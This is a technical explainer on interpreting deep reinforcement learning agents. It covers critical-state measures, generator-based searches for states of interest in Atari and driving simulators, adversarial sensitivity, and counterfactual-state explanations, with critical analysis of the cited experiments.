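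$T^+$, $T^-$, $S^+$ and $S^-$ select for extreme values and $T^\pm$ selects for high stakes, but none of them selects for a near tie between the best actions. For Kung Fu Master, a fighting game, the $T^\pm$ search produced a frame with enemies on both sides of a player in poor health, and Rupprecht and colleagues comment that the order of attack is critical there. A large $T^\pm$ can't establish that, because the gap would be just as large if attacking either side first were equally good and only standing still were bad, as with Q-values of (9, 9, 1). The difference between the two attacks' Q-values would show whether the order matters.

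### Agents without Q-values

A2C outputs action scores and a value estimate instead of Q-values. Rupprecht and colleagues applied $T^\pm$ to a Seaquest agent trained with ACKTR, a method related to A2C, and $T^-$ to an A2C agent in a driving simulator. Their formulas use one number per action, which they describe only as the agent's output.

The action scores are a poor substitute for Q-values in $T^+$ and $T^-$, because adding 100 to every score changes both targets by 100 but leaves the policy unchanged. The estimated value of the state is the natural replacement when looking for extreme values.

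The difference between two actions' scores determines how much more likely the agent is to take one than the other. If one score is 3 higher, that action is about 20 times as likely. $T^\pm$ applied to scores therefore measures how strongly the policy favors some actions over others. It reflects the stakes of the choice only if training made the agent decisive where its choice matters and random elsewhere.

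Huang and colleagues describe a way to approximate Q-values from a value estimate by simulating one step for each action and adding the reward to the discounted value of the next state. This works for recorded Atari frames because the emulator can return to that moment and simulate each action. It doesn't work for generated frames, which have no emulator state to restore.

Of the other agents in the Atari Zoo, Ape-X needs no special treatment, but Rainbow's probabilities first have to be converted into Q-values. Evolved agents' outputs only rank the actions, so the gap between outputs doesn't measure how much the choice of action matters.

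### Small changes that flip the action

A near tie and a sensitivity to small changes in the observation are different things. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two highest Q-values, the smallest change to the observation that makes them equal has a length of roughly

$$d \approx \frac{q_1 - q_2}{\lVert \nabla q_1 - \nabla q_2 \rVert}$$

The denominator measures how fast the difference between the two can change as the pixels change. A gap of 0.1 and a slope of 0.05 give a distance of 2, while a gap of 8 and a slope of 20 give only 0.4. A state like (9, 1, 1) can therefore be easier to flip than one like (9, 8.9, 8.8), even though flipping it loses far more value. The formula treats the network as linear, so it is only reliable for small changes.

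Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defines an unstable direction in a way that takes the cost into account. For a state $s$, a fixed small distance $\epsilon$ and a direction $w$ of length 1, the altered observation is $\hat s = s + \epsilon w$. The most unstable direction is the one that maximizes

$$\max_a Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*)$$

where $a^*$ is the best action in the original state. The result is zero if $a^*$ is still the best action after the change. Otherwise it is the amount by which the old choice now falls short, according to the agent's own estimates.

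Korkmaz uses the gradient to find the direction in which the softmax probability of the original action falls fastest. Combining these directions over all the states in ten games gives the single direction that best matches them overall. This direction has the same shape as an observation, so it can be displayed as an image showing the pixels to which the agent's decisions are most sensitive, whether or not they form an object.

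Korkmaz tested whether the main direction is stable by calculating it from two separate sets of games played by double DQN agents. The score in the table is 1 if the second set's direction captures as much of the first set's instability as the first set's own direction does. In the last column, the Carlini–Wagner perturbation method altered the observations in the second set to mislead the agent.

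| Game | Second set unaltered | Second set altered |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Bank Heist | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Road Runner | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 |

In Freeway, the same pattern of pixels destabilizes the agent in almost any situation. In Pong, even the direction from a second unaltered set captures only about half as much of the instability, so a single image of the agent's weak spot would be misleading.

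The agents Korkmaz examined still had unstable directions after being trained to resist such perturbations. These directions differed from those of ordinary agents and varied much more over time.

Unstable decisions seem to be common. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, found that the sensitive directions of agents in different Atari games are correlated. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found changes that lowered scores more than specially computed perturbations and were less noticeable, even though they used no information about the particular agent. If decisions are easy to flip in so many states, fragility alone is a poor way to select states worth inspecting. Combining it with the stakes is more useful, because this finds decisions that are easy to flip and have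 serious consequences if wrong.

### Believed and actual danger

All of these measures depend on the agent's own estimates, so a state can be deadly without scoring as critical or extreme. For example, Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent in their driving simulator among pedestrians who crossed the road only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then generated 16 frames in which the agent expected a low return. The frames showed traffic lights and other cars, but none showed the car about to hit a person. When they moved the agent to a version of the simulator in which pedestrians crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

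The missing collisions correctly suggested a weakness, but the evidence was indirect because the generator had learned from frames with careful pedestrians and may have been unable to draw one stepping in front of the car. Placing a pedestrian there by hand and reading the agent's value estimate would have been a more direct test.

In Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues searched for states with a high Q-value for a given action, and many of the resulting frames showed very little oxygen. Low oxygen would make sense for "up", but it appeared for every other action too. They concluded that the agent had not understood the need to surface, and suffocation was its main cause of death in actual play.

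The agent's discount factor of 0.95 may be part of the reason. At that rate, a reward loses half its weight after about 14 decisions, which is less than a second of play if the agent chose an action every fourth frame, as most do. Rewards five seconds away would then count for 2 percent of their full weight, compared with 47 percent at a discount factor of 0.99. Seaquest deducts no points for a lost submarine, so death matters to the agent only through the rewards it misses afterwards. Even accurate Q-values would therefore barely reflect an oxygen shortage until the last moments. The agent would still have a dangerous flaw, but the flaw would come from its training goal rather than a failure to learn.

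The gap between the best and worst action can also miss slow dangers when the discounting is mild, because a Q-value measures the effect of a single action, after which the agent returns to its policy. Suppose a submarine needs 30 decisions to reach the surface and has oxygen for 40. One wasted decision does no harm, so the gap is small. With oxygen for exactly 30, one wasted decision is fatal and the gap is large. With oxygen for 29, every action is fatal and the gap is small. $T^\pm$ would find the state with exactly enough oxygen, and $T^-$ would find the states in which it is already too late, but neither would find the long dive that caused the problem.

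The estimates can also be wrong. A DQN learns from the highest Q-value it predicts for the next state, and the highest of several noisy predictions tends to be too high. If three actions are all worth 5 but the network estimates 6, 5 and 4, the state looks better than it is, and the gap between the best and worst actions is 2 when it should be 0. Double DQN reduces the overestimation by choosing the action with one network and evaluating it with another, but random errors remain. Searching for the largest gap makes these errors matter more, because the search favors states where they exaggerate the gap.

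*Understanding RL vision* traced some of the CoinRun agent's inaccurate value estimates to features the network detected that weren't on the screen. These errors were too brief to affect how the agent played. A state can therefore look extreme because of a mistake that has no consequences in the game.

Critical states can help people judge an agent, mainly by exposing mistakes in situations that the agent treats as important. People are less likely to notice when an important situation is missing. Huang and colleagues showed people hand-picked sets of critical states from Pong. Participants trusted the agent much less if it took a wrong action in one of the states, but not significantly less if an important situation was left out, as if the agent had not recognized it as critical. In a second study with 60 people and two driving agents, participants who had seen each agent's critical states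 chose to take control from the worse agent more often, while those who had seen a one-minute video or random states did not.

For recorded play, researchers can measure the actual stakes by restoring the emulator to a chosen moment, trying each action, letting the agent play on several times and comparing the average returns. A check that takes less computation is to use another agent's Q-values, as Torrey and Taylor did with their teacher, or to combine the importance estimates of several agents, as Amir and Amir suggest. But a better agent's Q-values estimate the returns if that agent plays on. A submarine with little oxygen might look safe by those values because the better agent would surface in time, while the agent under study would stay down and suffocate.

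## Searching a generative model for states of interest

A target function can select recorded states, but Rupprecht and colleagues wanted to see situations the agent had never encountered. Plain activation maximization had produced only fooling images, so they trained a generator on frames from the agent's play and searched its latent space for frames that minimized the target function. The agent's weights stay fixed throughout, and the game doesn't have to run during the search.

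### Recording play and training the generator

The program first records 10,000 frames while the agent plays. For variety, the agent takes a random action 10 percent of the time. If the program records one frame per decision and the agent decides every fourth frame of the game, the recording covers about 11 minutes of play, so it will probably miss an event that happens once an hour. The random actions don't help much, because each lasts for only one decision. For example, if the agent keeps its submarine near the seabed, scattered random moves won't bring it to the surface.

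The generator comes from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn together. The encoder compresses a frame into 100 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the frame from them. After training, the decoder serves as the generator. For each of the 100 numbers, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$, and the program draws the number at random:

$$h_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$$

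Here $\epsilon_j$ comes from a standard normal distribution. Because this noise slightly changes the decoder's input each time, the decoder learns to produce similar frames for nearby points. A search can then move through the latent space in small steps.

Rupprecht and colleagues trained the generator on color frames, which look better, although the agent receives gray ones. A weighted sum of the color channels converts the generator's output to gray before it reaches the agent. Training made 2,000 passes through the recorded frames and took about four hours on one graphics card. It minimized the sum of three terms:

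$$L = L_p + 0.001\,L_a + 0.0001\,L_{KL}$$

### How the generator keeps the ball

An ordinary autoencoder minimizes the squared error between the original and rebuilt frames, counting every pixel equally. In Pong, it leaves out the ball, which covers very few of the frame's 7,056 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, erasing a one-pixel white ball adds as much squared error as getting every pixel wrong by 1.2 percent. The autoencoder can therefore reduce its error more by getting the background exactly right than by drawing the ball.

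The ball's changing position makes this worse. If the 100 numbers leave ten positions equally likely, the decoder minimizes squared error by drawing ten faint balls, each at a tenth of full brightness.

The reconstruction term $L_p$ corrects this by giving each pixel a weight:

$$L_p = \sum_i w_i\,(\hat s_i - s_i)^2$$

Here $s_i$ is a pixel of the real frame and $\hat s_i$ is the same pixel in the rebuilt one. The weight $w_i$ is the size of the gradient of the agent's output with respect to that pixel, divided by the total over all pixels. If the ball's pixel accounts for 5 percent of the total, it counts about 350 times as much as with equal weights.

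Rupprecht and colleagues calculated the weights with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass. In a sample of Seaquest frames, most of the weight fell on the submarine and nearby enemies. They acknowledge that such maps can look believable even for networks with random parameters, and they use the maps only to focus the generator's training, not to explain the agent.

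Objects that the agent ignores get little weight, so the generator can draw them badly or leave them out with almost no increase in the loss.

The term $L_a$ compares the agent's outputs, such as its Q-values, on the real and rebuilt frames:

$$L_a = \sum_k \big(A_k(s) - A_k(\hat s)\big)^2$$

The term $L_a$ penalizes differences in Q-values between two frames, even when the frames look alike to a person. It doesn't guarantee that a person can see what the agent responds to, because the generator might reduce $L_a$ with faint patterns that produce the right Q-values without showing the ball. The reconstruction term limits this.

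The last term, the KL divergence, measures how far the encoder's output is from a standard normal distribution:

$$L_{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big)$$

The KL term in the training loss is zero only if every mean is 0 and every spread is 1. It keeps the encoder from scattering the frames across the latent space and leaving gaps that the decoder never learned to handle. The frames instead fill a region around the origin, so the search can start from 100 random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, which usually decode to a reasonable frame.

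### Playing from rebuilt frames

Rupprecht and colleagues tested the generator by putting it between the game and the agent, a setup they call "generator goggles". The encoder and decoder rebuilt each frame, and the agent played from the rebuilt frames. If these frames keep everything the agent needs, its score should stay the same. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

| Setup | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
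|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Plain autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Weighted reconstruction only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |

With the plain autoencoder, the agent goes from winning Pong by an average of 14 points to losing by 8. The weighting recovers 12 of those 22 points, and comparing the outputs recovers the other 10. In Atlantis, most of the recovery comes from comparing the outputs. The full method scores one point higher than the original agent there, probably by chance.

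Q*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of cubes, is the exception. Even with the full method, the agent loses more than half its score, and the two improvements together recover only 5 of the 38 lost points. The rebuilt frames must lack something the agent uses or contain something that misleads it. A search may therefore find a Q*bert frame that the agent rates highly even though it would rate the real situation quite differently. This makes the Q*bert images weaker evidence about the agent than the Pong images, even if they look good.

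A generator that passes the test can still produce unreliable frames. The test uses frames from ordinary play, while a search targets extreme states, which the generator has had fewer examples to learn from. The generator also learned to match the outputs of the same agent used in the test, so that agent could score well by responding to faint patterns instead of a visible ball. A separately trained agent playing from the same frames would be a stricter test. Rupprecht and colleagues report this test for only three of their roughly 50 games.

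### Running the search

The search minimizes the target function $T$ plus a penalty:

$$E(\mu, \sigma) = T\big(A(G(h))\big) + \alpha\,L_{KL}(\mu, \sigma)$$

$G$ is the generator, and $h$ is drawn from a distribution with means $\mu$ and spreads $\sigma$, as before. The program starts from a random point. At each step it generates a frame, passes the frame to the agent and calculates the target function from the agent's outputs. It then backpropagates through the agent and the generator to adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Different random starts can lead to different frames.

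The penalty keeps the search near the region that the generator learned. Moving one mean from 0 to 3 adds 4.5 to $L_{KL}$, as does moving ten means from 0 to about 0.95. $\alpha$ sets how much the target value must improve to offset such a move. If $\alpha$ is very large, the search returns ordinary frames whatever the target is, and if it is zero, the search can leave the learned region without penalty.

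### Images from fifty games

Rupprecht and colleagues applied the method to double DQN agents for about 50 Atari games, using the same settings for each. For most games, they show four randomly chosen results instead of the best ones. Many results match the target. Searching for states where every action is good produced a frame of the agent shooting an enemy in Space Invaders and one of it overtaking a car in the racing game Enduro. In Beamrider, searching for a high Q-value for "left" produced a frame in which moving left avoids an enemy. In the underwater game Name This Game, searching for high-stakes states produced a frame with the player next to a pipe that supplies air.

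In Kung Fu Master, the search for states where even the best action has a low expected return found a screen with no enemies. The expected return can therefore be low because there is nothing to score from, even when the player is in no danger.

The searches also produced reasonable images for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the DQN had learned no meaningful policy. Rupprecht and colleagues present this as a strength of the method. This result also shows that a realistic image provides little information about the agent, because the realism comes from the generator.

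The same caution applies to the Seaquest agent trained with ACKTR, which Rupprecht and colleagues took from a public collection. They kept the generator's settings unchanged and got images of almost the same quality as the DQN's. The search for high-stakes states found scenes with low oxygen or nearby enemies. They conclude that the approach doesn't depend on the training algorithm. That holds for producing the images, but a large gap between ACKTR's outputs doesn't necessarily mean the same thing as a large gap between Q-values.

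Rupprecht and colleagues' first driving agent, trained with A2C, learned to go fast without swerving or hitting pedestrians. Its input was eight time steps of depth, object labels and a gray image. A search for states that call for braking mostly produced cars and people, but one of the three random samples showed an empty road. They take this as a sign that the agent brakes unnecessarily, a familiar problem in automated driving, but they report no test drive on empty roads to confirm it. The generator might instead have left out a distant car that the agent reacts to, much as the plain autoencoder lost the ball in Pong.

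### Low oxygen in Seaquest

The best-known finding is that the Seaquest agent had not learned to surface. The argument from the images has four steps:

1. Searches for a high Q-value for each action produced many frames with very little oxygen.
2. When oxygen is that low, "up" is the only sensible action.
3. An agent that had learned this would give every other action a low Q-value in those frames.
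4. The agent has therefore not learned that it must surface.

The searches maximize the Q-value of one action and ignore the others, so they don't show that the agent would choose a wrong action. Suppose one frame has Q-values of 9 for "up" and 8.8 for "left", and another has 3 for "up" and 5 for "left". A search for "left" would favor the first frame, although the agent would choose "up" in it. The high Q-value for "left" may only mean that the agent rates the state highly overall. Subtracting the highest of the other Q-values from the target would let the search find frames in which the agent prefers "left".

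A weaker conclusion is still possible despite this objection. If the agent rates states highly even though oxygen is low, then oxygen has little effect on its estimates. But low oxygen may be common in the generator's frames because the generator learned from frames like that. Oxygen falls at a constant rate, so an agent that keeps suffocating spends about a quarter of each dive with less than a quarter of its oxygen left.

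Comparing the search results with frames generated without any target would help show whether the agent treats low oxygen as bad. It does if low oxygen is rarer in the search results. If low oxygen is equally common in both, oxygen makes little difference to the Q-values. Rupprecht and colleagues don't report this comparison.

For Seaquest, however, the search for states in which even the best action is bad produced an image of a submarine that was out of oxygen, so the agent's value estimates apparently do fall at some point. The agent's steep discounting of later rewards could explain both results.

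Letting the agent play showed that it died mainly of suffocation, not from collisions with enemies. This observation does not depend on what the Q-values mean or what the generator tends to produce. It establishes that the agent fails to surface in time, but not whether the cause is the discount factor, a lack of exploration or something else.

The generated images gave the researchers a reason to look at how the agent died. They concede that the 10,000 recorded frames would also have revealed the flaw, but argue that a handful of generated frames is much easier to review. In Seaquest this advantage is small, since anyone who watches a few games can see the submarine run out of oxygen.

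### The missing pedestrians

The experiment with the driving agent trained among careful pedestrians relies on something that did not appear in the 16 generated frames. The argument can also be set out in steps:

1. The search finds states in which the agent expects a low return.
2. An agent that had learned the cost of hitting a pedestrian would expect a low return just before a collision.
3. None of the 16 frames shows the car about to hit a pedestrian.
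4. The agent has therefore not learned how serious such a collision is.

This works only if the generator could have produced an imminent collision and the search would have found it. But the generator was trained only on frames with careful pedestrians. If it couldn't produce a collision, the search would find none for any agent, including one that had learned to avoid pedestrians.

This premise strongly affects how much can be inferred from finding no collision frames. Suppose that an agent unaware of the danger never produces them. If a well-trained agent would produce at least one among 16 frames 90 percent of the time, finding none multiplies the odds that the agent is unaware by ten. If the generator can hardly draw collisions, so that a well-trained agent would produce one only 10 percent of the time, finding none multiplies the odds by just 1.1.

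To measure this, researchers could train a second agent among careless pedestrians, pair it with a generator trained only on scenes with careful pedestrians, and check whether the search produces collisions. Rupprecht and colleagues report no such control experiment.

If the agent ignores pedestrians, the reconstruction term gives them little weight, and the generator may draw them poorly. Collisions would then be missing because of the agent's blind spot, but the images would look the same as if the recording had contained no collisions.

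Another test settled the question when the agent ran over pedestrians who were looking at their phones. The search was more useful here than in Seaquest, because even long observation in the original simulator would have shown only careful pedestrians.

The experiment was not blind, however. The researchers built both versions of the simulator to test whether their method could reveal problematic behavior, so they knew where to expect a weakness. An outsider would have to notice unprompted that pedestrians were missing from the images, which may be hard, as the Pong study by Huang and colleagues suggested.

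### Improving the latent space

*Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022) keeps the gradient search but trains the autoencoder both to reconstruct the observation and to predict, from the same latent vector, the agent's value estimate, its confidence, and the gap between its best and worst actions. The search starts from a recorded state and continues until the chosen quantity has changed by a set amount.

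They compared this with an autoencoder trained only to rebuild observations, using 600 searches in a scenario from the strategy game StarCraft II. Their method reduced the number of anomalous scenes, which had errors such as half-drawn units or a second copy of a unique building, from 107 to 46. It also raised the share of searches that reached their goal from 81 to 97 percent.

Yeh and colleagues also tried to make each scene more plausible. They assumed that a plausible scene changes little when the autoencoder encodes and decodes it again, so they moved the latent point in the direction that reduces this change. This reduced the anomalies from 20 to 4 in a second kind of search, which moves in a straight line toward a recorded state with the desired outcome. In the gradient search, the anomalies fell only from 48 to 46.

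Their method uses the autoencoder's predictions to determine whether a search has succeeded. It never passes the generated scene to the agent, which might not react as predicted. This is a disadvantage compared with the Atari searches, in which Rupprecht and colleagues use the agent's actual outputs at every step.

*StressDream* (Seo, Veer et al., 2026) searches a much larger space. Its generator is a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. The model produces a video from random noise and a robot's planned actions. The search changes the noise, which consists of about a million numbers in the driving experiments.

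In so many dimensions, a simple penalty for unlikely noise fails. The origin is the most probable point of a normal distribution, but random draws almost never land near it. With 100 numbers, they lie about 10 units away, because many small contributions add up. A penalty that only pulls the search toward the origin would lead it to a region where the generator had little training. The KL term in the Atari method reduces this problem by also penalizing spreads far from 1, which keeps the drawn points at roughly the usual distance.

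Seo and colleagues penalize noise whose length differs from what is expected. Noise of the right length can still contain an unusual pattern, so they also penalize both correlated values and an uneven mix of coarse and fine detail.

Seo and colleagues also use a different target function. A separate vision-language model classifies whether the video shows a described event, such as a collision or a spill. The search therefore doesn't depend on the robot's own network to predict harm, which an agent may fail to do even in a deadly situation. With the search, they detected 94 percent of the actions that could lead to such outcomes, up from 54 percent without it. Choosing actions that avoided these outcomes raised a robot's success rate from 39 to 71 percent. The search is still limited to futures that the world model can generate.

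### Searching for situations that a simulator can run

A generated Atari frame has no corresponding emulator state, so the game can't continue from it. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore had to run their confirming tests from ordinary starting points. Several other methods search for situations that a simulator can load or reach, which allows a direct test of each result.

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, proposed an alternative to generating states. They pause the agent at a random moment, let an exploration program steer it somewhere unusual, then return control to the agent and record what it does. Every situation in the resulting videos is reachable, at least in the training environment. In a study with a simple grid world, these videos helped people more than other selections did on one of two tasks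 about the agent's behavior in a new setting. The method would not have revealed the driving agent's flaw, because the car's actions cannot change how carefully pedestrians behave.

In traffic simulation, a latent-space search can produce scenarios that can be run. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, STRIVE, which changes the latent variables of a learned traffic model until a rule-based driving program crashes. The model's decoder outputs vehicle paths instead of pixels. *LD-Scene* (2025) reuses STRIVE's autoencoder and adds a diffusion model in its latent space to generate dangerous scenarios.

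Seyam and colleagues search over the steering and acceleration of another car. They build a simplified copy of the driving network that takes object positions instead of camera images, so they can follow the gradient without rendering video. Since repeated searches tend to find the same failure, they sort the results by approach angle and timing and keep the closest encounter of each kind. They also discard scenes with no possible escape, about 15 percent of the total.

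Additional training on 50 scenes reduced one network's collision rate in a separate simulator from 28.0 to 12.2 percent, and another's from 37.5 to 19.2 percent. The second network's rate fell by 18.3 percentage points with scenes made for it, but by only 6.7 points with scenes made for the first, so the scenes captured weaknesses specific to the network they were made for. Rupprecht and colleagues have no comparable evidence for Atari. Swapping the states generated for two agents would show how much the images depend on the agent and how much on the game.

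In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a learned model's suggestions are right. They trained a world model on the log of an agent's training and used it to predict how the agent would fare from different starting conditions, such as a parking layout or the shape of a road. They then ran the 50 most promising conditions in the real simulator with the finished agent. The table shows how many of the 50 produced failures not already in the log, averaged over ten runs.

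| Task | New failures among 50 suggestions | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Keeping a humanoid robot upright | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Driving on a track | 12.2 | 6.8 |

For parking, random conditions produced 0.5 new failures in 50 attempts, and the search found about 29 times as many. Most of the search's suggestions still did not lead to a new failure. Old records were also unreliable, because the agent had improved since they were made. When Xu and colleagues repeated the recorded parking tests with the finished agent, more than half of the failures no longer occurred.

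Robotics researchers have also confirmed generated failures outside a simulator. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, edited images of a robot's workspace to include hazards, then used a video model to predict what the robot would do. They used a language model to propose and filter scenes instead of searching a latent space. In one video, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved as predicted.

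Small objects remain difficult for the video model, and in one clip an object appeared out of nowhere while the robot was handling another. A failure that occurs only in generated video may therefore be caused by the video model rather than the robot.

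## Generating the smallest change that alters the agent's action

Rupprecht and colleagues found many Seaquest frames with little oxygen, but their search could not show whether more oxygen would have changed the agent's choice. Counterfactual states address that kind of question. Each is a recorded frame changed just enough that the agent chooses a different action. One example comes from Space Invaders, where the player's ship moves along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens. In the recorded frame, the agent moves left and shoots. In the counterfactual state, one alien is gone and the agent moves right, which suggests that it had gone left because of that alien.

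If $s$ is the recorded frame and $a'$ is the action a person wants to ask about, the counterfactual state $s'$ is the solution to a constrained minimization:

$$s' = \arg\min_x\, d(x, s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_a \pi(x, a) = a'$$

Here $\pi(x,a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in frame $x$, and $d$ measures how much two frames differ. The constraint alone is easy to satisfy, since many recorded frames lead to any given action. But in most of them nearly every object is in a different position, so a person comparing one with the original frame couldn't tell which difference mattered. Keeping $d$ small removes the irrelevant differences.

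### Counterfactual states and adversarial examples

The formula also describes adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to alter the network's output. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that small manipulations of an agent's image input can easily mislead it. Both kinds of image change the agent's action, but a person can't learn anything about the game from an adversarial example because the change is too small to notice.

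The usual distance measure, the sum of squared pixel changes, even favors adversarial examples. Take a frame of 7,056 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Moving a one-pixel white ball changes two pixels by 1 each, for a sum of 2. Making every pixel lighter or darker by 1/255 gives a sum of only 0.11, and nobody would see the change. If both changes flip the action, the invisible one counts as smaller. Counting changed pixels instead would favor moving the ball, which changes 2 pixels rather than 7,056, but it would also allow a few stray dots that mean nothing in the game.

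Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, ran into this problem when they tried an existing method that changes pixels directly. Even after they searched extensively for good settings, the Atari frames it produced either looked identical to the originals or contained specks that resembled snow. They conclude that a high probability of the new action is a misleading sign of quality, because adversarial examples and obviously fake images can also produce it.

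A counterfactual state must therefore look like a frame from the game, a third condition that the formula leaves out. Olson and colleagues used a generator to meet it.

### Separating the action from the rest of the frame

Olson and colleagues studied agents trained with A3C, a close relative of A2C. Each agent's last hidden layer has 256 neurons, and one more layer turns their activity $z$ into a probability for each action. To collect training data, they let the agent play for 25 million steps, with a random action 20 percent of the time.

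An encoder $E$ compresses each color frame into 16 numbers. A generator $G$ rebuilds the frame from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. The idea is to change the probabilities later and see how the frame changes. But when trained only to reconstruct frames, the generator learned to ignore the probabilities, because the 16 numbers already contained enough information to rebuild the frame.

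Olson and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to leave out any information about the action. A third network, the discriminator $D$, tries to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers, while the encoder learns to make that impossible. For each frame, the encoder minimizes

$$\lVert G(E(s), \pi(s)) - s\rVert^2 - \lambda\, H\big(D(E(s))\big)$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the list of action probabilities and $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the discriminator's prediction.

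Suppose the agent fires whenever an alien is directly above its ship. The alien's position then reveals the action, so the encoder has to discard the position. The generator can still draw the alien in the right place by using the probability of firing. Lowering that probability makes the generator draw the alien somewhere else and leave the background unchanged.

The weight $\lambda$ is 50 for most agents. A small $\lambda$ makes the changes almost invisible, and a large one distorts the frames.

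A drawback of this design is that the generator learns which objects accompany which action in recorded play, and some of those objects may have no effect on the agent. For example, a Seaquest agent might surface when its submarine blinks, regardless of what the oxygen gauge shows. The gauge is low whenever the submarine blinks for lack of oxygen, so it helps predict the action. The encoder would therefore have to leave the gauge out of its encoding, and the generator could redraw the gauge along with the submarine. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the gauge affects the agent's action.

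### Moving towards the new action

Setting the new action's probability to 1 could produce unrealistic frames, because real agents may never output such probabilities. Olson and colleagues instead change the hidden activity $z$ and calculate the probabilities from it. An arbitrary $z$, which is a list of 256 numbers, may not match any real situation either, so they first compress $z$ with a Wasserstein autoencoder. Like the variational autoencoder in the previous section, it arranges its codes so that nearby points decode to similar and plausible results. An agent that acted on the rebuilt activity scored as well on average as the original agent.

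The encoder of this second autoencoder, $E_w$, turns $z$ into a code of 128 numbers, and its decoder $D_w$ turns a code back into hidden activity. The aim is to find the code $z_w$ closest to the original one for which the agent prefers $a'$. Gradient descent can't easily handle such a strict condition, so the program minimizes a sum instead:

$$\lVert z_w - E_w(z)\rVert^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(D_w(z_w), a')\big)$$

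The first term grows as the code moves away from its starting point, and the second falls as the new action becomes more likely. When the search ends, the program decodes the new code, calculates the action probabilities and passes them to the generator along with the original 16 numbers.

Minimizing the sum doesn't stop the search at the smallest change that alters the action. Raising the new action's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the second term by 1.6, which is enough to offset the penalty for moving about 1.3 units from the starting point. And because the distance is measured in hidden activity, a small move can change the picture a lot.

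The agent never receives the generated frame during the search. The altered hidden activity leads to the new action, but training does not include a test of whether the frame would produce that activity in the agent.

### Keeping bullets in the picture

The bullets in Space Invaders are as easy to lose as the ball in Pong. Olson and colleagues preserve them with loss clipping, which replaces a pixel's loss with a constant whenever the loss is below that constant:

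$$\max(\text{loss},\, C)$$

The loss is constant for pixels that are already nearly right, so they contribute no gradient and don't affect training. With $C = 0.0001$, this applies to every pixel within 2 brightness levels (out of 255) of its correct value.

Suppose every background pixel in an 80-by-80-pixel frame is off by two levels and a white bullet of four pixels is missing. Without clipping, each background pixel contributes a gradient of only about 0.016, but the roughly 6,400 background pixels together contribute about 100. The bullet's four pixels contribute 2 each, or 8 in total, so most of the training would go into correcting errors that nobody can see. Clipping removes the background's contribution, so the bullet dominates the gradient.

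Loss clipping treats all objects alike, unlike the pixel weights that Rupprecht and colleagues used. This equal treatment is an advantage if the aim is to discover what an agent ignores.

Small objects still disappear occasionally, and other errors remain. In one Seaquest example, the generator drew two submarines, although the training frames never contained more than one. In another, an enemy appears on the left and the agent sensibly turns its submarine around while firing. In a Q\*bert example, the agent would have hopped to the upper left if the square to the upper right had already changed color.

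### How real the frames looked

Olson and colleagues tested the realism of their Space Invaders frames on 30 people who were not experts in machine learning. After playing the game for five minutes, each person rated 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Ten images were real frames, ten came from the full method, and ten from an ablated version that used only the generator to produce frames directly from the agent's hidden activity.

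The average ratings were 1.93 for the ablated version, 4.00 for the full method and 4.97 for real frames. The extra networks make the frames more realistic. The paper reports no significant difference between the full method and real frames (p = 0.458), but this doesn't establish that they look equally real. Their averages are almost one point apart on a scale where 4 means "more than half real" and 5 means "most parts real".

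### Finding the agent that could not see its ship

The second study tested whether counterfactual states help people find a flawed agent. It required a flaw that people couldn't spot by watching the agent play, and several candidates failed:

- An agent that saw only half of the screen stayed in that half.
- An agent that couldn't see bullets hid under the barriers for most of the game.
- Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were.
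- Without seeing the aliens, no agent learned to play well.

Olson and colleagues trained an agent for 160 million steps with its own ship hidden from view. It scored almost as well as a normal agent.

Sixty people took part, 30 for each kind of explanation. They played the game, watched a video of each agent, and said which one had a malfunction and which of four objects it couldn't see. They then studied 20 explanations, ten per agent. Each explanation showed the original frame, a changed frame, and a copy of the original with the differences highlighted. For each one, they marked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. At the end they saw a chart of their answers and answered the two opening questions again.

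One group saw generated counterfactual states, while the other saw real frames from 25 million recorded steps. For each original frame, the program picked the recorded frame with the most similar hidden activity among those where the agent had chosen a different action.

| Explanation | Found the flawed agent before | Found it after | Named the hidden object after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated states | 57% | 90% | 60% |
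| Nearest real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody in either group had named the hidden object correctly after the videos. Guessing both answers at random would succeed 12.5 percent of the time, so participants did hardly better than chance on this harder question when they saw the nearest real frames.

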